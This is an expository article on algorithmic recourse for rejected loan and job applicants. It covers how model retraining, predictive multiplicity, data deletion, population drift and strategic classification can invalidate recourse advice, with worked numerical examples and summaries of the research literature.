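# Algorithmic recourse, strategic classification and model updates

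## What algorithmic recourse is and why it assumes a fixed model

Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person rejected by a prediction model on what they could change so that the model would accept them. Banks use such models to decide on loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and some courts to help decide on bail. Most research on recourse is less than ten years old, and nearly all of it began from the simplifying assumption that the model stays the same while the person makes the changes.

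Suppose a bank rejects a loan application from someone who earns £30,000 a year, and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant changes jobs, reaches £45,000 two years later and applies again. By then the bank has trained a new model on more recent borrowers. The new model requires £47,000, so the bank rejects them again. The £30,000 and £45,000 figures come from an example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) raised the problem of the second rejection in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*: lenders retrain their models periodically, but the methods that generate the advice treat the current model as permanent.

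The model in such a case is a classifier, a function that takes facts about the applicant, called *features*, and returns one of two answers. Features might include income, debts or the number of credit cards. Most classifiers first turn the features into a single number, the *score*. The *decision maker*, the organisation that runs the model and acts on its output, accepts everyone whose score reaches a cutoff, the *threshold*. Recourse is a set of changes that raises a rejected applicant's score to at least the threshold.

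Usually many such sets exist, and the literature looks for the easiest. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem, and most later work has kept some version of it:

$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \; \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = \text{accept}$$

Here $x$ is the applicant's current features, $a$ is a list of changes to them, $A(x)$ is the set of changes available to this person, and $f$ is the classifier. Recourse is *valid* for a model if it satisfies the constraint with that model as $f$, so recourse that is valid for one model can fail under its replacement. *Invalidation* occurs when an updated model rejects a person who carried out the changes.

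The set $A(x)$ limits the advice to changes that are possible. For example, nobody can lower their age, and a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes features a person can act on, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a consequence of something else, such as a credit score, and those that cannot change, such as a birthplace.

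*Cost* is a numerical stand-in for effort, and it is the weakest part of the set-up. Most papers use a distance between the old and new features; *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), for instance, adds up the absolute changes. A distance treats a change and its reverse as equal, although, as Karimi and colleagues point out, spending \$500 is easier than saving it. They find no agreed definition of cost, only ad hoc formulas based on sensible intuitions, so any claim about the "cheapest" recourse is equally imprecise.

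### Two ways to solve the problem

Wachter and colleagues approached the problem from the side of explanation. They wanted to tell people why a decision went against them without describing the inside of the model, and their answer was the *counterfactual explanation*: the nearest set of feature values that would have produced a different result. To find it they minimise

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, \big(f_w(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

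where $x'$ is the new set of features, $y'$ is the score the person needs, $d$ is the distance from where the person started, and $w$ stands for the model's internal weights. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises straying far from the applicant's real situation. The procedure solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ so that missing the target hurts more, and solves again until the score is close enough.

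This search holds $w$ fixed and adjusts one person's data, whereas training adjusts $w$ to fit the data. Any optimiser that can train the model can therefore also run the search. The calculation itself assumes that the model is fixed.

For $d$ they recommend the sum of absolute changes, with each change divided by how much that feature typically varies across the population. Minimizing this distance tends to change only one or two features, which makes the advice easy to read. The choice of distance mattered in their test on law-school data, where they trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and entrance-exam score, and asked what each student would need for an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance the search returned impossible values, including a grade average of 8.4 on a four-point scale once they had forced the race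 variable to be 0 or 1. With the recommended distance, the counterfactual for a student with an exam score of 18.3 raised the score to 34.9 and changed nothing else. But for the two Black students in the published examples, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white. This is useful evidence about the model, but the students can't use it as advice. The method can produce such results because it doesn't restrict the search to changes a person can make.

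Ustun and colleagues put that restriction first. Their method handles only linear classifiers, which score people by a weighted sum of their features. For each feature the person can change, they list a finite grid of permitted changes and rate the difficulty of each. An integer program, a standard optimisation over yes-or-no choices, selects one grid value per feature so that the weighted changes make up the shortfall in the score with the least total difficulty. In their experiments the solver finished in under a tenth of a second.

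If no combination of changes would get the person a favorable decision, the solver proves it, so the decision maker knows that the person has no recourse under the model. The method of Wachter and colleagues cannot prove this, because a gradient search can fail even when a solution exists. Ustun and colleagues also produce a list of options, which they call a flipset, by re-solving the problem while forbidding the combinations of features already used. One person whom their model refused credit could reverse the decision by raising their most recent card payment from \$0 to \$790, or by raising it to \$515 and having two months with a zero balance instead of one.

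They measure cost in percentiles of the population, so going from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income can count as harder than going from the 50th to the 55th. This is probably closer to effort than a raw distance, but unless an expert supplies better weights, it still treats a percentile of one feature as equally hard to gain as a percentile of another.

### Why the cheapest change stops at the boundary

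Suppose a model scores applicants by $x_1 + x_2$ and has a threshold of 2. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) scores 1, so the changes to the two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, must add up to at least 1. Suppose also that cost is the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2}$. Since $a_1^2 + a_2^2 \ge (a_1 + a_2)^2/2$, with equality only when $a_1 = a_2$, the cost is at least $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$, and only $a_1 = a_2 = 0.5$ achieves it. The lowest-cost recourse therefore moves the applicant to (1, 1), where the score is exactly 2.

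The method of Wachter and colleagues approaches the same point from below. With a target of 2 and the same distance measure, the final score is $2 - \sqrt{2}/(4\lambda)$, which is about 1.65 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 1.96 when $\lambda$ is 10. The score gets closer to 2 as $\lambda$ increases but never exceeds it. If cost is instead the sum of absolute changes, (1.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1.5) tie at a cost of 1, and all three lie on the line where the score equals 2.

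The recourse that takes the least effort lies exactly at the acceptance threshold, whatever the particular numbers. If it lay strictly inside the accepted region, the applicant could make every change slightly smaller and still be accepted, with less effort. This assumes that the score varies smoothly, that smaller changes take less effort, and that smaller changes are possible whenever larger ones are.

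The last condition can fail. If the applicant in the example can change each feature only in steps of 0.4, the lowest-cost valid change is two steps in one feature and one in the other, which gives a score of 2.2 at a cost of 0.89. The resulting margin of 0.2 is only a side effect of the step size.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, formalized this geometric argument. They proved that under conditions much like these, which the usual cost functions meet, least-cost recourse is fragile to arbitrarily small uncertainty about the applicant. However small the permitted error, some person within that distance of the applicant could follow the same advice and still fall short. Their example is a borrower who reaches the savings target a bank has set, but whose working hours have dropped slightly in the meantime.

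The theorem concerns shifts in the person, but shifts in the model can also invalidate recourse, because an applicant exactly on the decision boundary has no margin for either. If the threshold in the example rises from 2 to 2.1, or the weight on $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.95, the applicant at (1, 1) is rejected.

An obvious remedy is to aim slightly higher. Ustun and colleagues briefly mention such a "buffer" as a way to protect people who might unknowingly change a feature that the advice did not list. In the example, aiming for 2.1 raises the cost by a tenth, from 0.71 to 0.78. The right size for the buffer depends on how far the model might move, which the optimisation problem does not represent. Rawal and colleagues concluded that the lower the cost of recourse, the more likely a model update is to invalidate it.

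### Causes, effects and interventions

The example so far assumes that each feature can be changed without affecting the others. Real features depend on one another, and advice that ignores this can misstate both the effort required and the result. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) note in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual explanation describes the feature values a person needs but not how to reach them. They propose recommending *interventions* instead. An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and the features that depend on it change accordingly. This is usually written $do(X = \theta)$.

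Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use a toy model in which savings, $x_2$, equal income, $x_1$, plus other influences. For the applicant at (0.5, 0.5), the other influences are zero. Raising income by 0.5 also raises savings by 0.5, so the applicant reaches (1, 1) with an effort of 0.5 instead of 0.71. Reaching the boundary by raising savings alone takes an effort of 1, because income does not respond to savings. The causal version gives better advice but still leaves the applicant on the boundary.

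Working this way requires knowing which features influence which, and in general we cannot learn that from observational data alone. Wachter and colleagues left causes out on purpose, because they thought it was too much to ask companies to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public, and that people could learn a good deal from counterfactuals without them. That seems right for someone checking whether a bank has the wrong figure for their income, but it is less convincing for someone about to spend two years acting on a counterfactual.

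The causal direction between a feature and the outcome that the model predicts also matters. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for a software engineering job. Its model has learned that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree in the subject or a lot of recent activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The degree is a *cause feature*, because studying for it makes a person a better engineer. GitHub activity is an *effect feature*, because people who are already good engineers tend to produce more of it. Either one raises an applicant's score, but more GitHub activity doesn't make the applicant a better engineer, and free tools will post daily contributions on a user's behalf.

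A least-cost method pointed at this model will tend to recommend the GitHub activity, which is far less work than a degree. König and colleagues compare two causal alternatives. Write $\hat{L}$ for the model's decision and $L$ for whether the person is really qualified, with a superscript $p$ for the situation after the person has acted. *Causal recourse* is the cheapest intervention $a$ for which

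$$P(\hat{L}(X^p) = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r,$$

where $t_r$ is the probability of success that the advice aims for. *Improvement-focused causal recourse* is the cheapest intervention for which

$$P(L^p = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t_r.$$

Causal recourse aims at acceptance ($\hat{L}$) and can recommend changing features that are effects of qualification. Improvement-focused recourse aims at qualification itself ($L$), so it can recommend changing only causes, and if the model is accurate, acceptance follows with high probability. Ustun and colleagues had already pointed out that applicants who get a loan by changing their score without becoming better able to repay can end up in default.

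Until somebody refits the model, though, the degree and the GitHub activity are equally good ways to get an interview.

### The assumption, and how it fails

The early work had reasons for holding the model fixed. Ustun and colleagues defined recourse as a person's ability to get the desired outcome "from a fixed model". Their main purpose was to audit whether a given classifier shuts some people out for as long as it is in use, so no other model mattered. Wachter and colleagues recognised the difficulty of using counterfactuals as guides to the future. They thought the advice would help where models change little or where the decision maker keeps the old model in force for that applicant, and they suggested that companies could commit by contract to honour it. There is also a technical reason, since the constraint in the optimisation problem needs a definite $f$ and future models do not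 exist yet.

Experiments by Ustun and colleagues show how much recourse depends on the choice of $f$. They trained nine versions of a simple model on data about 30,000 credit-card holders, varying only a parameter that controls how many features the model uses. The error rate on new data barely changed across the nine, but the median cost of recourse nearly doubled, from 0.20 to 0.39, so the typical person had to shift some feature by 39 percentiles instead of 20. Some versions gave every rejected person a way to be accepted, but others did not because they relied on a feature recording whether the person had *ever* defaulted.

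Another test used a different credit dataset and left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The median cost of recourse for young adults rose from 0.14 to 0.66. These figures measure the cost of recourse under each model, not how often an update invalidates advice already issued. But they indicate that recourse depends on both the applicant and the model, so a decision maker who replaces the model may also change the recourse available.

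The rule for acceptance can change in four ways. First, a lender may retrain its model on newer or corrected data, as lenders routinely do. Second, a decision maker who expects applicants to adjust their features to the rule may redesign it with that in mind, which is the subject of *strategic classification*. Third, the advice can stop working because many people follow it. In an example from König and colleagues, if many applicants automate their GitHub activity, that activity stops indicating skill, and a refitted model may ignore it. Fourth, where places are limited, the cutoff can rise even though the scoring has not changed. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) illustrates this with a group of rejected candidates who follow their advice and reapply at the same time as a stronger newcomer, so one of them is rejected again.

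## How ordinary retraining cancels recourse

Suppose the applicant in the two-feature example follows the advice and moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), where the score $x_1 + x_2$ is exactly 2. Meanwhile the bank retrains its model on newer loans, in which the first feature predicts repayment better than it used to and the second predicts it worse. The new score is $1.2x_1 + 0.6x_2$, and the threshold is still 2. The applicant now scores 1.8, so the bank rejects them again. The new model may well be more accurate, and nothing the applicant did caused the change.

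Whether an applicant gets the loan after retraining also depends on which features they improved. The points (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) both scored exactly 2 under the old model, but they score 2.1 and 1.5 under the new one. Someone who put all their effort into the first feature therefore gets the loan, while someone who put it all into the second falls well short. Aiming for an old score of 2.1, the buffer tried earlier, wouldn't have helped an applicant who improved both features equally, because (1.05, 1.05) scores only 1.89 under the new weights.

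Nobody knows the new weights when the bank gives its advice. If the bank had known them, it could have recommended moving to about (1.23, 0.87), which both models accept, at a slightly higher cost (0.82 instead of 0.71).

### Testing recourse against a newer model

Rawal and colleagues measured how often updates break recourse with a test in six steps:

1. Draw a sample of real data, $D_1$.
2. Train a classifier, $M_1$, on it.
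3. Compute recourse for the people $M_1$ rejects.
4. Draw a new sample, $D_2$, in which the patterns may have shifted.
5. Train a second classifier, $M_2$, on $D_2$, with the same type of model and the same settings.
6. Apply $M_2$ to the recourses from step 3 and count how many it rejects.

$M_1$ accepts all of these recourses by construction, so the invalidation rate is the share that $M_2$ rejects. The test favors the recourses, since it assumes that people make the recommended changes exactly and that nothing else about them changes in the meantime.

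They ran it on three pairs of datasets. For a shift over time, they used about 8,400 bail records from 1978 and 8,600 from 1980. For a geographic shift, they used school records of 129 students in Jordan and 122 in Kuwait, with a model that predicts who will pass. For a data correction, they used 900 records from a German credit dataset and 900 from a later, corrected version. The table gives the percentage of recourses that $M_2$ rejected, with the number of recourses in brackets. "Program" is the integer program of Ustun and colleagues, "search" is the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, and a dash means the method found no recourse for anyone.

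| Model | Bail, program | Bail, search | Schools, program | Schools, search | Credit, program | Credit, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97 (5,592) | 98 (5,601) | 77 (47) | 66 (47) | 8 (154) | 4 (154) |
| Random forest | 0.05 (4,435) | 0.7 (5,196) | – | 76 (17) | 35 (20) | 37 (258) |
| Boosted trees | 0 (1,459) | 0.5 (5,187) | – | 57 (14) | 8 (25) | 24 (253) |
| Linear support vector machine | 3 (6,108) | 100 (6,108) | 90 (40) | 100 (54) | 100 (1) | 0 (1) |
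| Small neural network | 19 (1,521) | 91 (4,955) | – | 50 (2) | – | – |
| Larger neural network | 0 (1,817) | 0.1 (763) | – | 30 (33) | 0 (1) | 0 (57) |

The bail result for logistic regression is the most worrying. Replacing the 1978 model raised accuracy on the 1980 records only from 94% to 95.4%, but cancelled nearly all the recourse that the old model had generated. On the credit data, replacing the old logistic regression raised accuracy on the corrected records from 51% to 75%, yet no more than 8% of the recourses failed. A decision maker therefore can't tell from the change in accuracy how much recourse an update will cancel.

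The method that generates the advice can matter as much as the model. For the support vector machine on the bail data, both methods gave recourse to the same number of people, but the update invalidated 3% of the recourses from one method and all of those from the other. Causal recourse was no safer. Rawal and colleagues could test it only on the credit data, for which they had a causal model. The update invalidated none of the 61 causal recourses for logistic regression but 96% of the 256 for the random forest.

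These are early findings, and several credit and school figures in the table rest on only one or two recourses, including the 100% and the 0% for the support vector machine on credit. The switch between Jordan and Kuwait is also an unrealistic example of an update, because few organisations would replace a model for one country's schools with a model for another's. The bail figures deserve more weight because they rest on hundreds or thousands of recourses, though they come from a single pair of years. A 2026 benchmark has since compared eight kinds of update.

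Rawal and colleagues also built an artificial case much like the two-feature example, in which the label is positive when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. They either changed the weight on one feature by up to 60% or moved the average of both features. Larger shifts generally invalidated more recourses, in places 100% of them, but moving the averages downward did not invalidate any. When they moved the averages upward, recourses failed even though the true rule linking features to outcome stayed the same and every model was more than 99% accurate. Presumably the recourses sat so close to the fitted boundary that a tiny movement of it was enough to invalidate them.

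### Why cheaper recourse should fail more often

Rawal and colleagues argue that lower-cost recourses are more likely to be invalidated when a model is updated. They split a recourse's cost into the distance $q$ from the applicant to the decision boundary and the distance $l$ from the boundary to the recommended point, so the total is $q + l$. They assume that the boundary's movement averages out to zero, and that $q$ has the same average for any two recourses being compared. The lower-cost recourse must then have the smaller $l$ on average, and a point closer to the boundary is more likely to end up on the wrong side after an update.

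The argument depends mostly on the assumption about $q$, which can fail even for a linear model. In the two-feature example, moving to (0.5, 1.5) covers a Euclidean distance of 1 and moving to (1, 1) covers 0.71. Both points lie exactly on the old boundary, so all of the extra distance goes into $q$, and the farther point scores lower under the new weights. The argument supports the narrower claim that going further past the boundary in the same direction makes recourse safer.

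They also derive a formula for the simplest kind of update, in which a linear boundary moves a distance $\delta$ into the accepted region without tilting:

$$Q = \int_0^{\delta} \rho\, e^{-\rho l}\, dl = 1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

$Q$ is the share of recourses that the update invalidates. The integral adds up the recourses whose margin $l$ is smaller than the shift $\delta$, assuming that margins follow an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$ and therefore average $1/\rho$. If the average margin is 0.1 ($\rho = 10$), a shift of 0.05 invalidates 39% of recourses, 0.1 invalidates 63%, and 0.2 invalidates 86%. For features that take only ordered, discrete values, the formula becomes $1 - (1-\rho)^\delta$.

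The weak point is the exponential distribution, which Rawal and colleagues justify by noting that each step of the search for recourse depends only on the step before, and by assuming that the search has the same probability $\rho$ of stopping at every step. But an optimiser stops when it reaches the boundary, not at random, so an exact least-cost method leaves every applicant with a margin of zero. The formula covers that case as the limit where $\rho$ grows without bound, and there any tightening invalidates everyone's recourse.

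The formula also assumes that the boundary shifts in parallel. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.1 does shift it in parallel, by about 0.07, but changing the weights to 1.2 and 0.6 tilts it. Rawal and colleagues argue that $Q$ is a lower bound for curved boundaries that shift in parallel, but their proof is loose. They write that the linear case *maximizes* the probability, whereas a lower bound requires the linear case to minimize it. The formula is best read as an illustration of how quickly a small margin disappears.

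### Equally accurate models that disagree

Step 5 kept the type of model and the settings the same so that any difference between the two models would come from the data. For many types of model this doesn't quite work, because a single dataset often supports several models that have almost the same error rate but make different decisions about particular people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. A bank's choice among these models is nearly arbitrary, and its next retraining may produce a different one.

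Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, tested what happens to recourse when the bank does so. On two credit datasets, they trained sets of linear models and random forests with error rates within about five percentage points of each other, then computed recourse for one model and checked it against the rest. They also defined a "cost of negative surprise", the extra effort a person needs to satisfy a second model as well as the first. They express it as the average effort for one model divided by the average effort for both, so 1 means no surprise. For the single applicant in the two-feature example, the ratio would be 0.71 / 0.82, or about 0.86.

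Their main comparison was between least-cost methods and methods that only recommend points resembling real people in the data. The recommendations that resembled real people carried over to other models more often in almost every test, except in transfers from random forests to linear models on one dataset. One rejected applicant, who had three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late, shows why. The integer program recommended reducing the payments 30 to 59 days late to two and having two *more* payments 60 to 89 days late. This satisfied the model because of a quirk that there is no reason to expect in another model. The method that stayed close to real data recommended having no late payments at all.

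This kind of advice takes more effort to follow. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that staying within the data at most doubles the effort if the method has a perfect description of the data, and they expect the gap to be larger in practice.

Deep neural networks are even less stable. Training usually starts from random weights set by a number called the *random seed*. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) trained a base network on each of six datasets, computed recourse for it, and then trained 100 more networks on the same data with different seeds. They repeated this with the original starting weights and one randomly chosen record removed from the training data.

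Among recourses that pointed to the nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance, retraining with a new seed invalidated 56% on German credit data, 61% on home-equity credit lines and 72% on Taiwanese credit cards. Retraining without one training record invalidated 36%, 55% and 27%, respectively. The results depended heavily on the search method. For a method that widens its search radius step by step until it finds an accepted point, a new seed invalidated 11% of recourses on the home-equity data and a lost record invalidated 4%. On a seizure dataset, both figures were 94%. Some of the invalidation that Rawal and colleagues found for neural networks could therefore come from retraining itself.

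Black and colleagues also tested whether low-cost recourse fails more often in these networks. In a linear regression, cost explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation rates across recourses, and no more than 6% on five of the six datasets. Cost explains so little because, unlike a linear model, where moving away from the single boundary is always safer, a neural network has a boundary made of many pieces, and someone who moves further from the nearest piece may be approaching another. Black and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a network with one hidden layer.

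Black and colleagues found that stable recourses were nearly always farther away than the closest ones, but that distance alone isn't enough to identify them. Their method instead looks for nearby points where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. This reduced invalidation to between 0% and 16% in all their tests, while the average distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71 on the home-equity data and from 4.49 to 6.23 on the German data. Their supporting theorem covers only changes to the network's last layer, and it bounds how far the boundary's local direction can change, so it doesn't guarantee that any given recourse stays valid.

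### Deleting records from the training data

That experiment tests the loss of one random record, which also happens in practice. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them ask an organisation to delete their data. Some legal scholars have argued that continuing to use a model built on the deleted data could be illegal. If so, one person's deletion request would force an update that affects everyone else's recourse.

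Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, asked how bad this could get. For linear regression the effect of deleting record $i$ has an exact formula. The model's weights change by

$$d_i = (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \cdot \frac{r_i}{1 - h_{ii}}$$

where $X$ holds the features of everyone in the training data, $x_i$ holds the features of person $i$, and $r_i$ is how far the model's prediction for that person was from the truth. The number $h_{ii}$, the *leverage*, measures how unusual the person's features are. The score of anyone's recourse can then change by at most the length of $d_i$ times the length of their feature list. The most disruptive people to delete are unusual ones whom the model predicts badly.

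To find the most damaging deletions, the researchers tried removing each record in turn, kept the removal that invalidated the most recourses, refitted the model and repeated the process up to 14 times. On data about law students and home-equity borrowers, removing five records from the training data of a linear model invalidated up to 95% of recourses. (The paper's abstract gives the number of records as two and its list of contributions gives it as one, but the main results support five.) A kernel model that approximates a very wide neural network needed about nine removals. Five records are a tiny fraction of the law-school dataset, which describes 21,790 students. Removing them probably has such a large effect because almost all the recourses sit at the same threshold, so a slight shift in the wrong direction invalidates most of them at once.

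Removing records at random did far less harm, so 95% is what an adversary with full knowledge could achieve. To defend against this worst case, Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation...*, look for the lowest-cost recourse that would stay valid whichever $k$ of the $n$ training records the organisation deleted. There are too many combinations to retrain a model for each, so they estimate how much each single deletion would lower the score at a candidate point and require the point to pass even after subtracting the $k$ largest drops. For logistic regression, they prove that the extra cost grows no faster than $k/n$.

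In their tests they randomly deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the training data, 100 times. For logistic regression, nearly all the recourses stayed valid, at a cost of 1.35 on German credit data, compared with 0.82 for the nearest counterfactual and 1.45 for ROAR, a method that protects against every model in a chosen set. For neural networks, the method was still among the best, but its recourse had two to four times the cost of the nearest counterfactual. The experiments are a weaker test than the theorem might suggest. They used random deletions, although the guarantee concerns the worst ones, and set to zero the safety margin that the proof uses to absorb estimation error.

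Real deletion requests probably fall between random and worst-case. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes people who react to other people's deletions, and a guild whose members vote to have all their data deleted together. If the members resemble one another, deleting their data could shift the model in one direction, which random deletions rarely do.

### A fixed model and a changing population

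Recourse can also expire without a model update. Suppose the bank keeps the original model, $x_1 + x_2$ with a threshold of 2, and the applicant needs two years to add 0.5 to each feature. Meanwhile, a weak economy lowers everyone's $x_1$ by 0.05 a year. The applicant follows the advice in full but ends up at (0.9, 1), which scores 1.9, below the threshold.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, made time part of the optimisation problem. A person asks for recourse at time $t$ and their action takes effect at $t + \tau$. The best advice solves

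$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[C(\hat{x}^{t+\tau}, x^{t+\tau})\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(\hat{x}^{t+\tau})\big] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of changes, $x^{t+\tau}$ is what the person's features would be at time $t+\tau$ if they did not act, and $\hat{x}^{t+\tau}$ is what they would be if they did. $C$ is the cost, and $h$ is the classifier, which stays fixed and accepts people who score 1/2 or above. Both sets of future features are uncertain, so $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible futures, which come from a causal model in which each feature depends on its own past, other features, any trend and random noise.

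Their first result is that advice for a particular individual can't be optimal unless the future contains no randomness, because the best action depends on events that haven't happened yet. For a group of similar people, the best advice today is still the best later if the population is *stationary*, meaning roughly that its averages and patterns of variation don't change over time. If there is a trend, it generally isn't. In their one-feature example with a steady decline, the longer a person takes, the larger the change they need.

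They then show that for any fixed safety margin, some combination of trend and delay defeats it. This result is weak on its own, because it allows the trend to be as steep as necessary and leaves open whether ordinary trends are steep enough. Going back to the bank for fresh advice doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the new actions also take time. For linear classifiers that do change, De Toni and colleagues bound the total loss of validity by a sum of two terms, one that grows with the change in the model's weights and one that grows with the change in the person's features, so retraining and drift can add up.

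Their simulations added artificial trends and seasonal swings to three datasets, on loans, census incomes and criminal defendants, and compared existing methods, all with safety margins, against a method that looks ahead. On the loan data, between 78% and 92% of the existing methods' recourses were valid at time step 50, compared with 82% for the forward-looking method. By step 100, the existing methods had fallen to between 7% and 39%, and the forward-looking method to 72%, although its results varied widely from run to run. On the census data, one existing method stayed at 97% throughout, so planning for the trend did not improve validity there.

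The forward-looking method samples many possible future versions of the applicant from a forecast, finds the one for whom the current advice works worst, and adjusts the advice until it works for every version in the sample. On the loan data, its advice was to raise income, the feature with the trend, while the other methods' advice left income out.

All of this depends on an estimator of how the population evolves. It has to capture which features influence which, the size and direction of the trends, and the amount of noise. The theory also assumes that no hidden factor drives several features at once, and the person has to say how long they will take to make the recommended changes. In the simulations, the researchers supplied the causal graph and learned the rest from the first 50 time steps. On the data about defendants, the estimator underestimated the trend, and by step 100 the forward-looking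 method had fallen to 78%, behind an existing method at 87%. With a perfect forecast, it beat all the existing methods.

A real lender would have to learn these trends from records of the same people across successive applications. Banks hold such records but rarely publish them, and De Toni and colleagues could not test their method on any.

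## Strategic classification: setting a rule for people who will respond to it

Retraining changes a model because the data have changed, but a decision maker may also change a rule because it expects applicants to respond to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the number of books stops predicting how well children do. The usual remedy in strategic classification is a stricter rule than the original data would suggest, so an applicant who is still working towards the old rule may meet it and be rejected under the new one.

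### The game between decision maker and applicant

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game. The decision maker knows which people are truly qualified and what it costs them to change their features, and publishes a classifier $f$. Each applicant sees $f$ and either stays at their current features $x$ or pays to move somewhere else. The classifier then judges them at the new position, $\Delta(x)$. The payoffs are

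$$\text{decision maker: } \Pr\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big] \qquad\quad \text{applicant: } f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$$

where $h(x)$ is the truth about the applicant and $c$ is the cost of moving. Both $f$ and $h$ take the value 1 for a qualified or accepted person and $-1$ otherwise, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. An applicant therefore moves only if some accepted position costs less than 2 to reach.

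The decision maker's payoff depends on how well the decision fits the applicant's *original* features. The game therefore treats every change as gaming and cannot represent an applicant who becomes better qualified by making the change.

Economists call this a *Stackelberg* game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The decision maker can work out how people will respond to each possible rule and then pick the rule that gives the most correct decisions after they respond.

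### Why the threshold rises

Take a single feature, and simplify the payoffs so that acceptance is worth 1. Moving up costs 2 per unit, moving down is free, and people at 1.0 or above are qualified. The obvious threshold is 1.0. But anyone above 0.5 can reach 1.0 for less than acceptance is worth, so a threshold of 1.0 admits all of them. If the decision maker raises the threshold to 1.5, only people who started above 1.0 find it worth the cost, and the rule sorts people correctly again. (Someone at exactly 0.5 or 1.0 is indifferent, and the model assumes that they stay put.)

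| Starting point | Qualified | Cost to reach 1.0 | Decision at threshold 1.0 | Cost to reach 1.5 | Decision at threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no | 1.2 | reject | 2.2 | reject |
| 0.7 | no | 0.6 | accept | 1.6 | reject |
| 0.9 | no | 0.2 | accept | 1.2 | reject |
| 1.2 | yes | 0 | accept | 0.6 | accept |
| 1.6 | yes | 0 | accept | 0 | accept |

Suppose the bank told the applicant at 0.9 to reach 1.0, then raised the threshold to 1.5 while they were doing so. They reach 1.0 at a cost of 0.2, and the bank rejects them. Going on to 1.5 would cost another 1.0, which is all that acceptance is worth to them. By the bank's standard the rejection is correct, because the applicant was unqualified to begin with and the new threshold is meant to keep such people out.

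If the bank had added a small buffer and told the applicant to reach 1.05, getting there would have cost the applicant 0.3. Reaching 1.5 would then have cost only another 0.9, less than the 1 that approval was worth, so carrying on would have made sense. The bank would have approved someone the threshold was meant to exclude, and the applicant, at a total cost of 1.2, would have been better off never starting. This can't happen in Hardt and colleagues' game, because everyone moves once, from their original position, under one rule.

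In practice, a decision maker has to find the threshold from examples. The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues takes a sample of people whose qualifications are known, works out the highest threshold that each person would find worth reaching, and picks the one that would produce the fewest errors on the sample. For the five people in the table, those thresholds are 0.9, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.1, and the algorithm picks 1.7, which produces no errors. That threshold would still reject qualified people between 1.0 and 1.2, because the sample included no one in that range. With more examples, the chosen threshold approaches 1.5.

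### What the cost function decides

The method extends to many features if the cost of moving is *separable*. In the simplest version, every position has a price $g$, and a move costs the difference in price if the new position is dearer and nothing otherwise:

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; g(y) - g(x)\}$$

For such costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets as close as desired to the best possible payoff, in reasonable time and with a reasonable number of examples. The result holds whatever rule determines who is qualified, even one too complicated for any efficient algorithm to learn.

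This is because the best rule can simply be a cutoff on how hard a position is to reach. People can move without effort between positions that are equally hard to reach, so a rule that accepts one of them in effect accepts everyone who can reach any of them. The features that count towards acceptance are therefore the ones that are hard to change.

Redesigning the rule can therefore change the weights as well as the threshold. In the earlier bank example, people are scored by $x_1 + x_2$. Suppose that raising $x_1$ by one unit costs 2 and raising $x_2$ by one unit costs 1. The strategic rule then scores people by $2x_1 + x_2$ instead. Suppose two applicants start at (0.5, 0.5). One moves to (1.5, 0.5) at a cost of 2 and scores 3.5 under the new rule. The other moves to (0.5, 1.5) at a cost of 1 and scores 2.5. Each applicant's score under the new rule has risen by exactly the cost of the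 move. A least-cost recourse method would have told both applicants to raise $x_2$, but a cutoff between 2.5 and 3.5 accepts only the one who raised $x_1$.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because moving between any two positions must be free in at least one direction. In the example, (0.5, 1.5) and (1.0, 0.5) have the same price, so a person could swap a unit of savings for half a unit of income, or the reverse, without effort, which few real applicants can do.

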